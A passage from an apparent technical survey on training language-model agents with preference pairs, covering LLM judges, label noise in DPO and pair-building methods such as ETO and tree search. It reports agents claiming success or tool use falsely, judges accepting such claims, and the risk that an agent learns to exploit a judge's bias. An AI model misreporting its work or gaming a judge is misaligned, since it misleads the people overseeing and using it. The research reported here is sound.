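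An attempt earns the full reward for its answer only if all three verdicts are "yes". If the errors were independent, the bigger judge would get all three verdicts right on $0.89 \times 0.83 \times 0.81 \approx 60\%$ of trajectories. Whether or not they are independent, it can't do so on more than 81%. These accuracies are for verdicts on single attempts, so they don't show how often the judge would rank two attempts correctly. If most of the 100 trajectories were good, a judge that always answered "yes" would also have scored well. Counting errors separately on good and bad attempts would reveal this problem.

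### Judges of web agents

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale, with 1,302 trajectories from agents built on four language models. The tasks ranged from online shopping to office software. Six web-agent researchers labelled the trajectories for success, unintended side effects and pointless repetition. When a second person labelled the same trajectory, the two agreed about success 89.3% of the time.

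Lù and colleagues tested twelve judges. Precision is the share of attempts the judge called successful that really succeeded. Recall is the share of real successes that the judge called successful.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with a text outline of the final page | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a screenshot of the final page | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, with a text outline of the final page | 64.3% | 89.8% |
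| Llama 3.3 70B, with a summary of how the pages changed | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| The web benchmarks' own rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |

No judge reached 70% precision. If 30 of a student's 100 attempts succeed, a judge with GPT-4o's figures would accept about 36 attempts, of which 25 are real successes, and reject 64, of which 5 are real successes. If accepted attempts are then paired at random with rejected ones, about 64% of the pairs have a success as the chosen attempt and a failure as the rejected one, only 2% have the reverse, and 28% contain two failures. In the pairs with two failures, the chosen attempt is one the judge wrongly accepted, so training on them favours failures that look like successes.

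The judges often accepted the agent's account of what had happened. In one task, the user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it was the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the user wanted to buy the cheapest cereal with a character on the box. The agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. On one set of tasks, the GPT-4o judge put the Qwen2.5-VL agent's success rate at 52.6%, while the experts put it at 33.3%.

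Giving the judge more evidence did not reliably help. GPT-4o mini had a precision of 64.5% with a screenshot, 61.5% with the text outline and 62.1% with both. It was much worse at spotting side effects. Only about 7% of the attempts it flagged had any, so using those flags as a penalty would mostly punish harmless behaviour. These judges all date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models are much stronger. The percentages are therefore probably out of date, but the mistakes are still easy to test for.

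The benchmarks' own rules erred in the other direction, by rejecting correct answers. One question asked for the national park closest to Maine's largest city, and the rule accepted only the exact string "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the right answer in a full sentence. On one set of tasks, the rules ranked the Qwen2.5-VL agent above the GPT-4o agent, while the experts ranked the GPT-4o agent higher. A developer who tests a judge only against an environment's automatic score may count some of the judge's correct verdicts as errors.

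### Judges of tool-using agents

Pairwise labelling needs a pairwise test. Plan-RewardBench, the test set that Wang and colleagues built with their panel of judges, has 1,171 pairs of trajectories in four families:

| Family | Pairs | What a good attempt does | A typical fault in the rejected attempt | Human agreement ($\kappa$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses a harmful request in time | Helps with it | 0.86 |
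| Tool irrelevance or unavailability | 275 | Answers directly, or admits that no tool fits | Claims to have used a tool | 0.81 |
| Robust error recovery | 361 | Works out why a call failed and changes it | Repeats the same call | 0.75 |
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of the task | Leaves parts undone or repeats work | 0.71 |

The trajectories run from 2 to 64 turns, with a mean of 10.6. About 70% are ordinary attempts by a range of models. The rest contain planted faults, such as a dropped constraint or a budget that doesn't add up. Wang and colleagues made some of the hardest pairs by editing the agent's text in a high-scoring attempt to introduce a single fault, leaving the tool calls and their outputs unchanged.

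They also kept the chosen and rejected attempts similar in length, so that preferring short or long attempts would not help the judge. This worked in most families, but in safety refusal the judge's input averages 1,219 tokens for a chosen attempt and 2,233 for a rejected one, so a judge that just preferred short attempts could do well there.

The kappa values measure agreement between two people who independently labelled 291 of the pairs. If each person picked each side about half the time, they agreed on roughly 86% of planning pairs and 93% of safety pairs. The values don't show how often people agree with the panel of language models that produced the benchmark's labels, and any errors by the panel would distort the scores below.

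Wang and colleagues tested three kinds of model: general judges, which are prompted language models; scalar reward models, which score each trajectory separately; and generative reward models, which are trained to compare two responses and write a critique. They gave the general judges and generative reward models each pair in both orders. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Evaluator | Hard multi-turn planning | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Tool irrelevance | Average |
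|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Plus (general judge) | 69% | 74% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| GPT-5 (general judge) | 46% | 69% | 85% | 70% | 69% |
| Qwen3-4B (general judge) | 60% | 69% | 57% | 60% | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 8B (general judge) | 36% | 52% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| RRM-32B (generative reward model) | 62% | 67% | 60% | 61% | 66% |
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar reward model) | 65% | 70% | 59% | 67% | 69% |

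The average also includes three other sets of planning tasks, so it gives planning extra weight. On it, the six scalar reward models score from 53% to 69%, the three generative ones from 65% to 66%, and the twelve general judges from 51% to 70%. It is therefore hard to predict how good an evaluator is from its type, and differences of a point or two between the top evaluators could easily be noise.

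Differences between task families are much larger. General judges score from 41% to 85% on safety refusal. GPT-5 has the highest score there but gets 46% on hard multi-turn planning. The planning family has only 73 pairs, so 46% is consistent with guessing, but not with an accuracy of 85%. A developer who trains an agent to plan should therefore test the judge on planning.

Length hurts too, but it depends on how one measures it. By the number of tokens, accuracy is fairly stable on short inputs and drops sharply beyond 32,000, where several evaluators do worse than chance. Pairwise judges suffer most. No single trajectory in the set is longer than about 30,000 tokens, so only the longest pairs can pass 32,000, and this collapse probably rests on few examples. By the number of turns, the pattern is different:

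| Turns | General judges | Scalar reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 60.2% | 56.8% |
| 6–15 | 62.5% | 58.0% |
| 16–20 | 71.8% | 64.8% |
| 21–30 | 64.2% | 57.8% |
| 31 or more | 65.8% | 52.0% |

General judges do better on the longest trajectories than on the shortest, while scalar reward models fall almost to chance on the longest. However, the mix of tasks changes with length, and the shortest group is mostly tool-irrelevance tasks, which may be hard for other reasons. Together, the two results suggest that pairwise judges struggle more with a large amount of text than with a large number of actions. If so, shortening long tool outputs may help, as long as the relevant details are kept.

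An accuracy of 70% can still be useful. In another test, an agent built on Qwen3-32B made four attempts at each task in a function-calling benchmark, and each evaluator chose which attempt to submit. Choosing at random scored 49.3, and always choosing the best attempt would have scored 61.5. Qwen-Plus scored 55.1, about half of the possible gain over random choice, while the Llama judge scored 49.4. Errors do less harm in selection than in training, because a wrong choice affects only one task and leaves the agent's weights unchanged.

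### What wrong labels do to the loss

Under the Bradley-Terry model, even correct labels are not unanimous. Suppose that A would win 90% of true comparisons with B, and that the judge flips 20% of the labels at random. A then wins when the true label favours A and the judge leaves it alone, or when the true label favours B and the judge flips it:

$$\tilde p = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74.$$

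Let $m = \beta\,[h_\theta(A) - h_\theta(B)]$ be the margin between the two trajectories in the DPO loss. Averaged over many such comparisons, the loss is

$$-\tilde p \log \sigma(m) - (1 - \tilde p)\log \sigma(-m).$$

Its derivative is $\sigma(m) - \tilde p$, so the minimum is where $\sigma(m) = \tilde p$, or

$$m = \log\frac{\tilde p}{1 - \tilde p}.$$

With true labels the margin is $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$. With the judge's labels it is $\log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05$, so the student still learns to favour A, but less strongly. At $\beta = 0.1$, the student's odds of producing A rather than B grow by a factor of about 35,000 with the judge's labels, compared with 3.5 billion with true labels.

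For any true rate $p$ and flip rate $q$,

$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1 - 2q)\left(p - \tfrac12\right),$$

so random flips pull the observed rate towards one half but never past it, unless the judge is wrong more often than right.

| Labels flipped | Observed rate for A | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |

More data can make up for this kind of noise. When two trajectories are close in quality, a flip rate of $q$ multiplies the number of labels needed to tell which is better by about $1/(1-2q)^2$. This factor is 2.8 at a flip rate of 20% and 6.25 at 30%. The best judges on Plan-RewardBench have an error rate of roughly 30%.

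The calculation describes an average over many similar comparisons, but in practice a judge labels most pairs only once, and DPO can keep widening the margin on a mislabelled pair as long as training continues. Random errors do the least damage when the data contain many pairs that illustrate the same behaviour, such as checking the pack size, and training stops before the student memorises individual labels.

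### Random and systematic errors

Overall accuracy does not show whether a judge's errors are random. Suppose a judge picks the better attempt in 80% of 200 pairs. The better attempt contains more written reasoning in 100 of the pairs and less in the other 100. If the errors are random, the judge should be right about 80% of the time in both groups. If it is right 95% of the time in the first group and 65% in the second, it favours long reasoning. More labels from this judge would teach the student that preference more reliably.

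DPO can greatly amplify such a preference. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot with 3 billion parameters on pairs in which the chosen reply had three bold headings and the rejected reply had two. The model's average number of headings per reply rose from 5.9 to 81, and it turned almost every word into a heading. When both replies in a pair had three headings, the average hardly changed. Nothing in the loss limits the student to three headings. A judge with a slight but consistent preference for headings could have a similar effect, although real pairs also differ in other ways that would weaken it.

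Wang and colleagues found several habits of this kind in judges of tool-using agents. Some judges preferred attempts with unnecessary tool calls to efficient direct answers. Some gave credit for any retry after an error, even an exact repeat of the failed call. When a user changed a request halfway through, weaker judges often rewarded the agent for finishing the original plan. If the bacon customer asked for a pack of four after the first search, such a judge might still prefer the attempt that bought a pack of two. In long conversations, some judges overlooked a harmful last step because the earlier steps had been helpful.

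A judge may also favour text in its own style. This is a particular risk when the student was trained earlier on the judge's demonstrations, because the attempt that sounds most like the judge may not be the one that solved the task. A simple check is to rewrite one attempt in a different style, without changing its actions, and confirm that the verdict stays the same.

A judge with 75% accuracy and scattered errors may therefore produce better training labels than one with 80% accuracy and a consistent bias, especially since the agent can learn to exploit the bias during training.

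### Can the judge be weaker than the student?

If a judge had to be better at the task than its student, the method would be useless for training the strongest models. People usually argue that it doesn't have to be, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. A solved sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. Likewise, checking that a finished order contains the right pack size is easier than finding the right listing among thousands.

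Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use this idea to explain why training a reward model and having it label fresh samples from the policy usually works better than DPO, even though it adds no new human judgements. They prove that both methods lead to the same policy under idealised conditions, including that the reward models and policies can express the same set of preferences. In their experiments on writing summaries, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new DPO pair. Training on these pairs beat ordinary DPO, even with the same starting model, human preferences and number of training steps.

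They suggest that the rule for recognising a good output may be simpler than the policy for producing one, and therefore easier to learn from limited data. In their example of a maze, a reward model can learn what counts as success from some examples of paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas learning a policy directly requires examples that show the right direction in every cell. Once the reward model has learned the simple rule, further training only has to search among policies that do well by that rule.

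One result with summaries supports this. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one the same size as the policy, and a larger one was not clearly better. But the summaries were single-turn responses, and the reward models were trained on human preferences for the same kind of task, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model with only a prompt can judge a long trajectory.

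With agents, how much easier it is to check a task than to do it depends on the request. To check that an order is gluten-free and under 50 dollars, a judge can read the product page. To check that it is the cheapest such product, the judge needs to know about products the agent never opened, which may mean repeating the search. Long records and false statements by the agent also make checking harder. The evidence on judge size is mixed. On Plan-RewardBench, a general judge with 4 billion parameters came within three points of the best, while one with 8 billion did no better than chance. ParaAgent made the cautious choice of a judge with 235 billion parameters for a student with 4 billion.

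Geng and colleagues argue that the trajectories themselves don't have to be good, as long as one is better than the other. In the experiment with headings, both replies had fewer headings than the student normally wrote, yet DPO still increased the number the student wrote. Fine-tuning directly on the three-heading replies reduced it to 4.4. Their "delta learning hypothesis" is that the difference between two weak responses can improve a student beyond the quality of either one.

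They tested this on general ability with Llama 3.1 8B, using the average score on eight benchmarks:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses from weaker models | 56.1 |
| DPO, the same responses over still worse ones | 64.5 |
| Fine-tuning on the student's own responses | 62.7 |
| DPO, the student's own responses over those of a 3B model | 64.3 |
| DPO, the 3B model's responses over the student's own | 63.2 |

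The gains from DPO are small, but imitating the same weak responses lowered the student's score by almost eight points, and reversing the labels made it slightly worse than before training. In a larger experiment, Geng and colleagues took chosen responses from a model with 3 billion parameters and rejected responses from one with 1.5 billion. A student with 8 billion parameters trained on these pairs matched Tülu 3, an open model with the same starting point whose developers had used far larger models to write the responses and GPT-4o to score them. The chosen responses had to be at least roughly as good as the student's own. Above that level, the gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses mattered more than the quality of the chosen response.

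In the experiments with model pairs, Geng and colleagues assumed that the larger model's response was better instead of using a judge. That assumption is right on average but wrong for some prompts, so crude labels can be enough when their errors are scattered and the two responses come from models of clearly different ability. When both attempts come from the same student, a person or a model has to work out which is better. These results all concern single responses. If they carry over to agents, a pair of failed shopping attempts could still be useful, provided that the judge can tell which failure is worse. For example, it could prefer an attempt that chose the wrong pack size to one that chose the wrong product.

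## Building the preference pairs

The developer has to decide which attempts the judge will compare. A pair can be built in three ways. A teacher can write one side and the student the other, the student can make two separate attempts at the task, or the student can write two continuations from the same state, so that both share everything that came before it.

| The pair | What the student can learn | Main cost |
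|---|---|---|
| A teacher's trajectory and the student's | To act more like the teacher and less like itself | A demonstration for every task |
| Two attempts by the student | To do more often what it does in its better attempts | Several attempts per task, and a judge that can tell similar attempts apart |
| Two continuations from one state | Which choice to make in that state | An environment that can return to the state, and often many more attempts to find out which continuation is better |

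### Pairing a teacher with the student

Exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO), the method that Song and colleagues introduced in 2024, became an early template. It works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on expert trajectories, and keep a frozen copy as the reference policy.
2. Have the student attempt each training task once.
3. Compare the environment's reward for this attempt with the reward for the expert's trajectory on the same task. The trajectory with the higher reward becomes the chosen side. If the rewards are equal, drop the pair.
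4. Train the student on the pairs with DPO.
5. Return to step 2 with the improved student, which also becomes the new reference policy.

If an expert had produced trajectory A and the student had produced trajectory B, WebShop's score would be enough to label A as chosen, without a judge. WebShop had 1,938 training tasks, so each round could yield at most 1,938 pairs.

Song and colleagues tested ETO on WebShop and two other text environments: ScienceWorld, which simulates school science experiments, and ALFWorld, which simulates household chores. They compared it with two other ways of improving a student after fine-tuning. Rejection sampling adds the student's own successful attempts to the expert data and fine-tunes again, so it ignores failures. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning method that trains directly on the reward. The student was Llama-2-7B-Chat, and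 the scores are average rewards out of 100:

| Training | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar tasks | ScienceWorld, new variations | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| SFT, then rejection sampling | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| SFT, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

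ETO scored highest in every test, and its largest gain over SFT was on new variations of the science tasks, such as boiling lead after training on boiling water. Its advantage over rejection sampling suggests that the failed attempts were useful. On WebShop, the SFT student scored only 63.8 even when it made ten attempts and the one with the highest true reward was kept. ETO therefore seems to have taught the student behaviour that it rarely produced by chance. The comparison with PPO is weaker evidence because PPO is hard to tune. Song and colleagues attribute its lower scores to instability, especially on ALFWorld, where the only reward is success or failure at the end.

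ETO's gains on shopping tasks were smaller in later tests with newer models. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, ran ETO three times on each of two Qwen2.5 students. On WebShop, it raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average reward from 60.6 to 61.9 and left the 1.5-billion-parameter student's at 56.6. On new ALFWorld tasks, it raised the larger student's score from 73.6 to 77.9 and the smaller student's from 58.0 to 66.4.

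Repeating the cycle helped for only one or two rounds in Song and colleagues' experiments. WebShop and ScienceWorld scores rose for two rounds and began to fall in the third. On ALFWorld, only the first round helped, and the second and third left the student worse than SFT alone. Every round used the same tasks, with the same expert trajectories as the chosen sides of the pairs, and Song and colleagues think the student overfitted to those trajectories.

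### Using a judge to drop pairs

Many tasks have no automatic reward. In *FinTrace*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a similar plan for financial research, where an agent answers questions by looking up company accounts, share prices and other data. They used a language model to filter the pairs.

They started with trajectories in which stronger models answered the questions. They randomly assigned each question to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. After cleaning, 8,196 of these reference trajectories remained. Each question came with 30 tools, including every tool used in its reference trajectory, others with similar descriptions, and others picked at random. The student therefore had to learn, for example, to distinguish a tool for income statements from one for income growth.

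Cao and colleagues fine-tuned the student on one part of the data and had it attempt the questions in the other part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compared each attempt with the reference, with the two presented in random order, and rated one better or both equal based on correctness, tool use, completeness and coherence. The researchers used a pair for training only if Claude rated the reference better.

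The judge could therefore remove a pair but not swap its chosen and rejected sides. Under ETO, a student's attempt that beats the expert's becomes the chosen side. Here the judge removed such pairs, so a frontier model wrote every chosen trajectory. The filter protects the student from learning to copy a poor reference, but it also discards cases in which the student did better. How much the filter helped is unclear, because the experiment has no run on unfiltered pairs.

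DPO had opposite effects on the two students, which were Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters:

| Measure | 8B, SFT | 8B, SFT then DPO | 32B, SFT | 32B, SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the final answer, 1 to 5 | 2.52 | 2.35 | 1.93 | 2.71 |
| Choice of tools, F1 from 0 to 1 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Attempts that ended without an answer | 10.2% | 16.3% | 43.9% | 5.8% |
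| Quality when there was an answer (calculated) | 2.69 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 2.82 |

Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to the students' capacity. The smaller student picks the wrong tool more often, so it needs more calls. DPO increased its calls further, from an average of 5.8 per question to 7.0. Unhelpful results filled the context window, and more attempts ran out of room before reaching an answer. The larger student's main fault after SFT was stopping without an answer. Its rejected trajectories were its own attempts, and many had this fault, so DPO directly discouraged it. The larger student also chose tools well enough to benefit from the extra searching.

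The last row of the table supports the emphasis on finishing. The scoring rubric gives 1 point when there is no answer, so the average score for the attempts that gave an answer can be calculated. That average hardly differs between the four students. About four fifths of the larger student's gain came from giving an answer more often, and the rest came from giving better answers. Prompting the agent to answer before it ran out of room might have achieved much of the same improvement.

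The role of model size is less certain. The larger student's SFT used five times the learning rate and about half as many passes through the data as the smaller student's, which may be why the larger student so often failed to finish. The tests also stopped every attempt after seven turns, so some of the smaller student's long searches may have hit that limit rather than the end of the context window.

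A language model also scored the answers. In the benchmark's main evaluation this was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also filtered the pairs, so a student could have gained points by adopting a style that the judge scores highly. Cao and colleagues checked the scores against human ratings of 90 trajectories. For answer quality, the weighted kappa between the judge and the average of two human raters was 0.72. A second judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, ranked the benchmark's 13 models in almost the same order. But neither check included the trained students. The share of attempts without an answer is more reliable because it can be counted without a judge.

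### Pairing two of the student's attempts

Pairs of the student's own attempts need no demonstrations, but they do need attempts of different quality. If the student succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ attempts include at least one success and one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

When attempts are scored only as success or failure, a usable pair needs one of each. With two attempts at a task, the chance of getting such a pair is 50% for a student that succeeds half the time, but only 18% for one that succeeds 10% of the time. Eight attempts would raise the 18% to 57%. Partial credit, as on WebShop, makes usable pairs more common because two failures can earn different scores.

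A very weak student may still learn nothing useful. Song and colleagues tried ETO on WebShop without any expert trajectories. They skipped the fine-tuning, had the untrained Llama model make several attempts at each task, and paired them by reward:

| Training without expert trajectories | Average WebShop reward |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| ETO | 12.5 |
| Rejection sampling | 48.4 |
| Rejection sampling, then ETO | 51.2 |

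Preference training made the untrained student worse. This suggests that pairs of failed attempts are not enough, at least for a student that seldom buys anything suitable. Rejection sampling gives such a student complete successful attempts to copy, whereas DPO only widens the gap in likelihood between two attempts and can do this by making both less likely. After rejection sampling had brought the student to a reasonable level, training on pairs of its own attempts added almost three points.

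In *Agent Q*, Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024) found a larger gain with a student that had already learned from WebShop demonstrations. The student bought exactly the right product in 28.6% of test tasks. Further fine-tuning on successful attempts raised this to 31.3%. DPO on successful attempts paired with failed ones raised it to 40.6% according to the paper's text, or 37.5% according to a figure caption.

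An experiment with social agents suggests that a student can learn more from its own trajectories than from a teacher's, even though its own are usually worse. *SDPO* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters for conversations in which each character has a private goal, such as persuading a friend to go camping. The winning conversations in the training data came from the student in one version and from GPT-4-turbo in another. GPT-4-turbo's conversations scored higher, but the student trained on them did slightly worse. When it talked to a copy of itself, it scored 8.11 out of 10 for reaching its goal, against 8.42 for the student trained on its own conversations. With GPT-4o as the partner, the scores were 7.90 and 7.96.

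Kong and colleagues noticed that the student gave GPT-4-turbo's replies a much lower probability than its own losing replies, and suspect that this gap made training less effective. The two replies in such a pair also differ in many ways unrelated to the goal, such as vocabulary and sentence length, and the student may learn those differences first. Two attempts by the same student have more in common, so more of the difference between them is likely to be relevant to the goal, but their similarity also makes them harder to judge.

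The rule for choosing the pair can also go wrong. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (Truong, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), the student makes several attempts and a language model checks each final answer against the correct one. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0. Each attempt then loses up to 0.05 points for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length, to separate attempts that are equally correct. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring attempts form the pair. These deductions are too small to rank a wrong answer above a right one. But if every attempt fails, the preferred attempt is a failure that used few calls and turns. Unless the developer drops such groups of attempts, the student learns to give up sooner.

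### Good turns in losing trajectories

Whatever the source, a pair of whole trajectories has only one label, so training penalizes B's sensible turns along with the wrong click at turn 4. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame for a result is called the credit assignment problem.

Training on whole trajectories can still work, because good turns appear in both winning and losing attempts, and with enough pairs most of the misplaced blame averages out. Suppose the student refines its search in half of its winning attempts and half of its losing ones. The updates in favour of refining a search then roughly balance the updates against it. If the student picks the wrong pack size in 5% of winning attempts and 40% of losing ones, the updates against that click outweigh the updates in favour of it.

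This averaging is less reliable when a teacher wrote the chosen trajectories. The student's phrasing of a sensible search may then appear only in losing trajectories, so training makes that phrasing less likely and no chosen trajectory offsets the effect. The problem is worse in long trajectories, which have more correct turns for each mistake. Song and colleagues list this as a limitation of ETO, which treats a losing attempt as if it had been wrong from the first action.

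One remedy is to compare single actions, but this needs a reliable label for each one. Song and colleagues tried it on WebShop. They followed the expert's trajectory up to some turn, let the student choose the next action, and used the final reward to decide whether that action was good or bad. With the same training settings as before, the average reward fell from 63.1 to 8.3. With a learning rate ten times lower and a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy, it was 62.8, no better than SFT. They suspect that the final reward was too inaccurate a measure of one action. For example, if a student makes a good choice at turn 2 but ruins the attempt at turn 4, the good choice gets a bad label.

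Truong and colleagues keep both attempts complete and match each step of the winning one to the most similar step of the losing one, based on the action, the tool and the information gathered so far. The matches must stay in order, and the loss compares the matched steps. For A and B, this would probably match search with search, opening a listing with opening a listing, and buying with buying. B's wrong click would have no match, because A never needed to choose a pack size. The loss would therefore leave out the one action that mattered, while still counting B's harmless steps as worse than A's.

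A and B differ from turn 1 onward. By turn 4 of B, the student is on a page that does not appear in A, so A provides no evidence about what to click there. To get that evidence, someone has to go back to B's fourth page and try something else.

### Branching from one state

Suppose that the shop's software restores the page from turn 4 of B. The student tries both buttons:

| | Continuation 1 | Continuation 2 |
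|---|---|---|
| Turns 1–3 | As in B | As in B |
| Turn 4 | Click "4 oz (pack of 2)" | Click "4 oz (pack of 1)" |
| Turn 5 | Buy | Buy |

The searches and the opened listing are now part of the prompt for both sides, so the loss rewards or punishes only the click and what follows. The pair also teaches the student what to do in a state it actually reaches, which a demonstration like A cannot do.

Putta and colleagues built such pairs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from programs that play Go. Each node of the tree is a web page together with the actions that led there. The steps are as follows:

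1. At a new page, the student proposes several actions.
2. A critic ranks them by how useful they look for the task. The critic is a frozen copy of the language model that the student started from. It picks the best action, then the best of those left, and so on.
3. The search selects an action, balancing those that have worked well against those it has rarely tried.
4. The student carries on from there until the attempt ends, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure.
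5. Every action along the path updates its average reward.

The value of an action $a$ in state $s$ combines the two sources of information:

$$Q(s,a) = \alpha\,\tilde{Q}(s,a) + (1-\alpha)\,\hat{Q}(s,a).$$

Here $\tilde{Q}$ is the average reward from the search, $\hat{Q}$ is a score based on the critic's ranking, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. Two actions from the same page form a preference pair if the search has tried both and their values differ by more than a threshold.

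For example, suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.5 and that the critic's first choice scores 1 and its last choice 0. At turn 4, suppose that "pack of 2" has led to success in three of four tries and "pack of 1" in none. If the critic also ranks "pack of 2" first, the values are 0.875 and 0, but the search results alone would have shown the difference. At turn 1, suppose that the vague search and the precise one have each led to success in two of four tries. Their success rates are equal, but if the critic ranks the precise query first, the values become 0.75 for the precise query and 0.25 for the vague one. The critic supplies a preference where the rewards are too sparse to show one. If it ranks the queries wrongly, the pair gets the wrong label.

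On WebShop, training on these pairs was only 0.9 percentage points better than DPO on whole trajectories. Putta and colleagues put this down to the short tasks, which took 6.8 steps on average. They found a bigger difference on OpenTable, a live restaurant booking site, where tasks took 13.9 steps and the student was Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters:

| Training | Successful bookings |
|---|---|
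| None | 18.6% |
| Fine-tuning on 600 successful attempts | 67.2% |
| Then DPO on whole trajectories | 71.8% |
| Or DPO on pairs from the tree, without the critic | 75.2% |
| Or DPO on pairs from the tree, with the critic | 81.7% |

Imitating successful attempts produced by far the largest gain. Branching added 3.4 points over comparing whole trajectories, and the critic added another 6.5. The critic's gain is one of the clearer signs that a language model's judgement can improve the pairs, even though the critic was no stronger than the model the student started from. However, the method also relied on a second judge. OpenTable gives no reward, so GPT-4V, a model that can read screenshots, decided whether each booking had the right date, time, party size and contact details. The reported success rates also rely on a judge of this kind.

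Letting the agent search during use, as well as during training, raised the rate to 95.4%. This gain is separate from the gain from training, and it requires the agent to try several routes through a live site before choosing one.

An agent in a simulated shop can easily go back by reopening a search page, but in other environments going back is sometimes impossible. An agent can't unsend an email, and it may not be able to rebook a restaurant table after cancelling the reservation. Putta and colleagues warn that an agent makes many mistakes during a search and that some may be hard to reverse. For such tasks, a developer would need to use a copy of the environment or stop each branch before the irreversible step.

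### How much to compare after the branch

Even when two continuations share a starting point, the developer must decide how much of each to include in the pair. Including only the first action from each isolates the choice, but an action's effect may depend on the actions that follow. Including the complete continuations captures those later actions, but training can then once again penalise turns that did nothing wrong because they appear in the rejected continuation.

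Kong and colleagues have a language model choose a segment in between. Their student first attempts a conversation, and a score below 7 out of 10 for its goal makes the conversation a candidate for the losing side. The rest of the procedure is as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads the conversation and picks out a reply by the student that mattered for the goal and could have been better.
2. The student restarts from just before that reply and completes the conversation five times.
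3. The best of the five becomes the winning side if it scores higher than the original. Otherwise, the developer drops the case.
4. GPT-4o selects the part of the winning conversation that made the difference, starting at the new reply. The losing side is a segment of equal length from the original.

In the paper's camping example, the student presses the friend to accept a campsite in the student's second message, and the friend chooses a hotel. In the new version of that message, the student agrees to a day in the park and proposes one night of camping later. The chosen segment covers the new message, the friend's answer and the student's next message. It leaves out the first two messages, which both versions share, and the closing pleasantries.

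The procedure produced 1,019 pairs, and in 89% of them the segment had this length of three messages. Training on different lengths gave these scores for reaching the goal, with the student talking to a copy of itself:

| What the pair compares | Goal score |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 7.81 |
| One message | 7.95 |
| Three messages | 8.40 |
| Five messages | 8.34 |
| A segment chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 |
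| Everything from the weak reply onwards | 8.19 |
| Whole conversations sampled from the start (ETO) | 8.29 |

Comparing several messages worked clearly better than comparing one. Letting GPT-4o choose how many to compare brought a smaller gain over always using three. Whole conversations did worse than segments that started midway, even though their winning sides had higher scores. Pairs of segments with unequal lengths did badly, and in two cases the student could no longer hold a conversation. Kong and colleagues connect this to the normalising term in the loss, which cancels in their derivation only when both sides have the same number of turns.

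Three of the researchers checked GPT-4o's choices in 40 of the pairs. On average, they found its choice of the weak reply correct in 68%, wrong in 5% and debatable in the rest. For its choice of segment, they found 63% correct and 4% wrong. A wrong pack size should be easier to locate than a mistake in pursuing a social goal, which is more a matter of opinion, as long as the record shows the correct size. GPT-4o also scored the conversations for the training data and in the final test. The test scores come from one run per student, so the smaller differences in the table may not appear in repeat runs.

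In the bacon task, GPT-4o would have to identify turn 4 of B as the mistake. The student would then generate new continuations from that page until it bought two packs in one. The segment could contain only the click, because both sides of the pair end with the same purchase.

Gao and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Preference Learning, divides each expert trajectory into segments of related actions, such as walking to the fridge, opening it and taking out an apple. In the best version, GPT-4o chooses the segments. The student starts from the state where a segment begins and produces its own sequence of the same length. The expert's segment is the chosen side of the pair, and the student's sequence is the rejected side. In the bacon task, a segment might consist of opening a listing and choosing a pack size. The expert's segment would end with "pack of 2" and the student's, perhaps, with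 "pack of 1".

To estimate the value of each group, the student continues from its end five times, and the final rewards from the environment are averaged. No language model judges these groups. Pairs of short groups with a wide gap in value enter training first, followed by longer groups and pairs with closer values. The final loss is the sum of DPO losses on groups, whole trajectories and continuations from single steps, plus an ordinary loss for imitating the expert.

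The results for the Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters, averaged over three runs, were as follows. IPR is an earlier method that compares continuations from each step of an expert trajectory, and the last column also covers a database task:

| Training | WebShop reward | ALFWorld, new tasks | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60.6 | 73.6 | 60.9 |
| Whole trajectories (ETO) | 61.9 | 77.9 | 63.5 |
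| Continuations from single steps (IPR) | 62.0 | 78.1 | 63.8 |
| All levels, groups of three actions | 62.0 | 78.6 | 66.3 |
| All levels, groups cut by GPT-4o | 63.0 | 84.1 | 67.3 |

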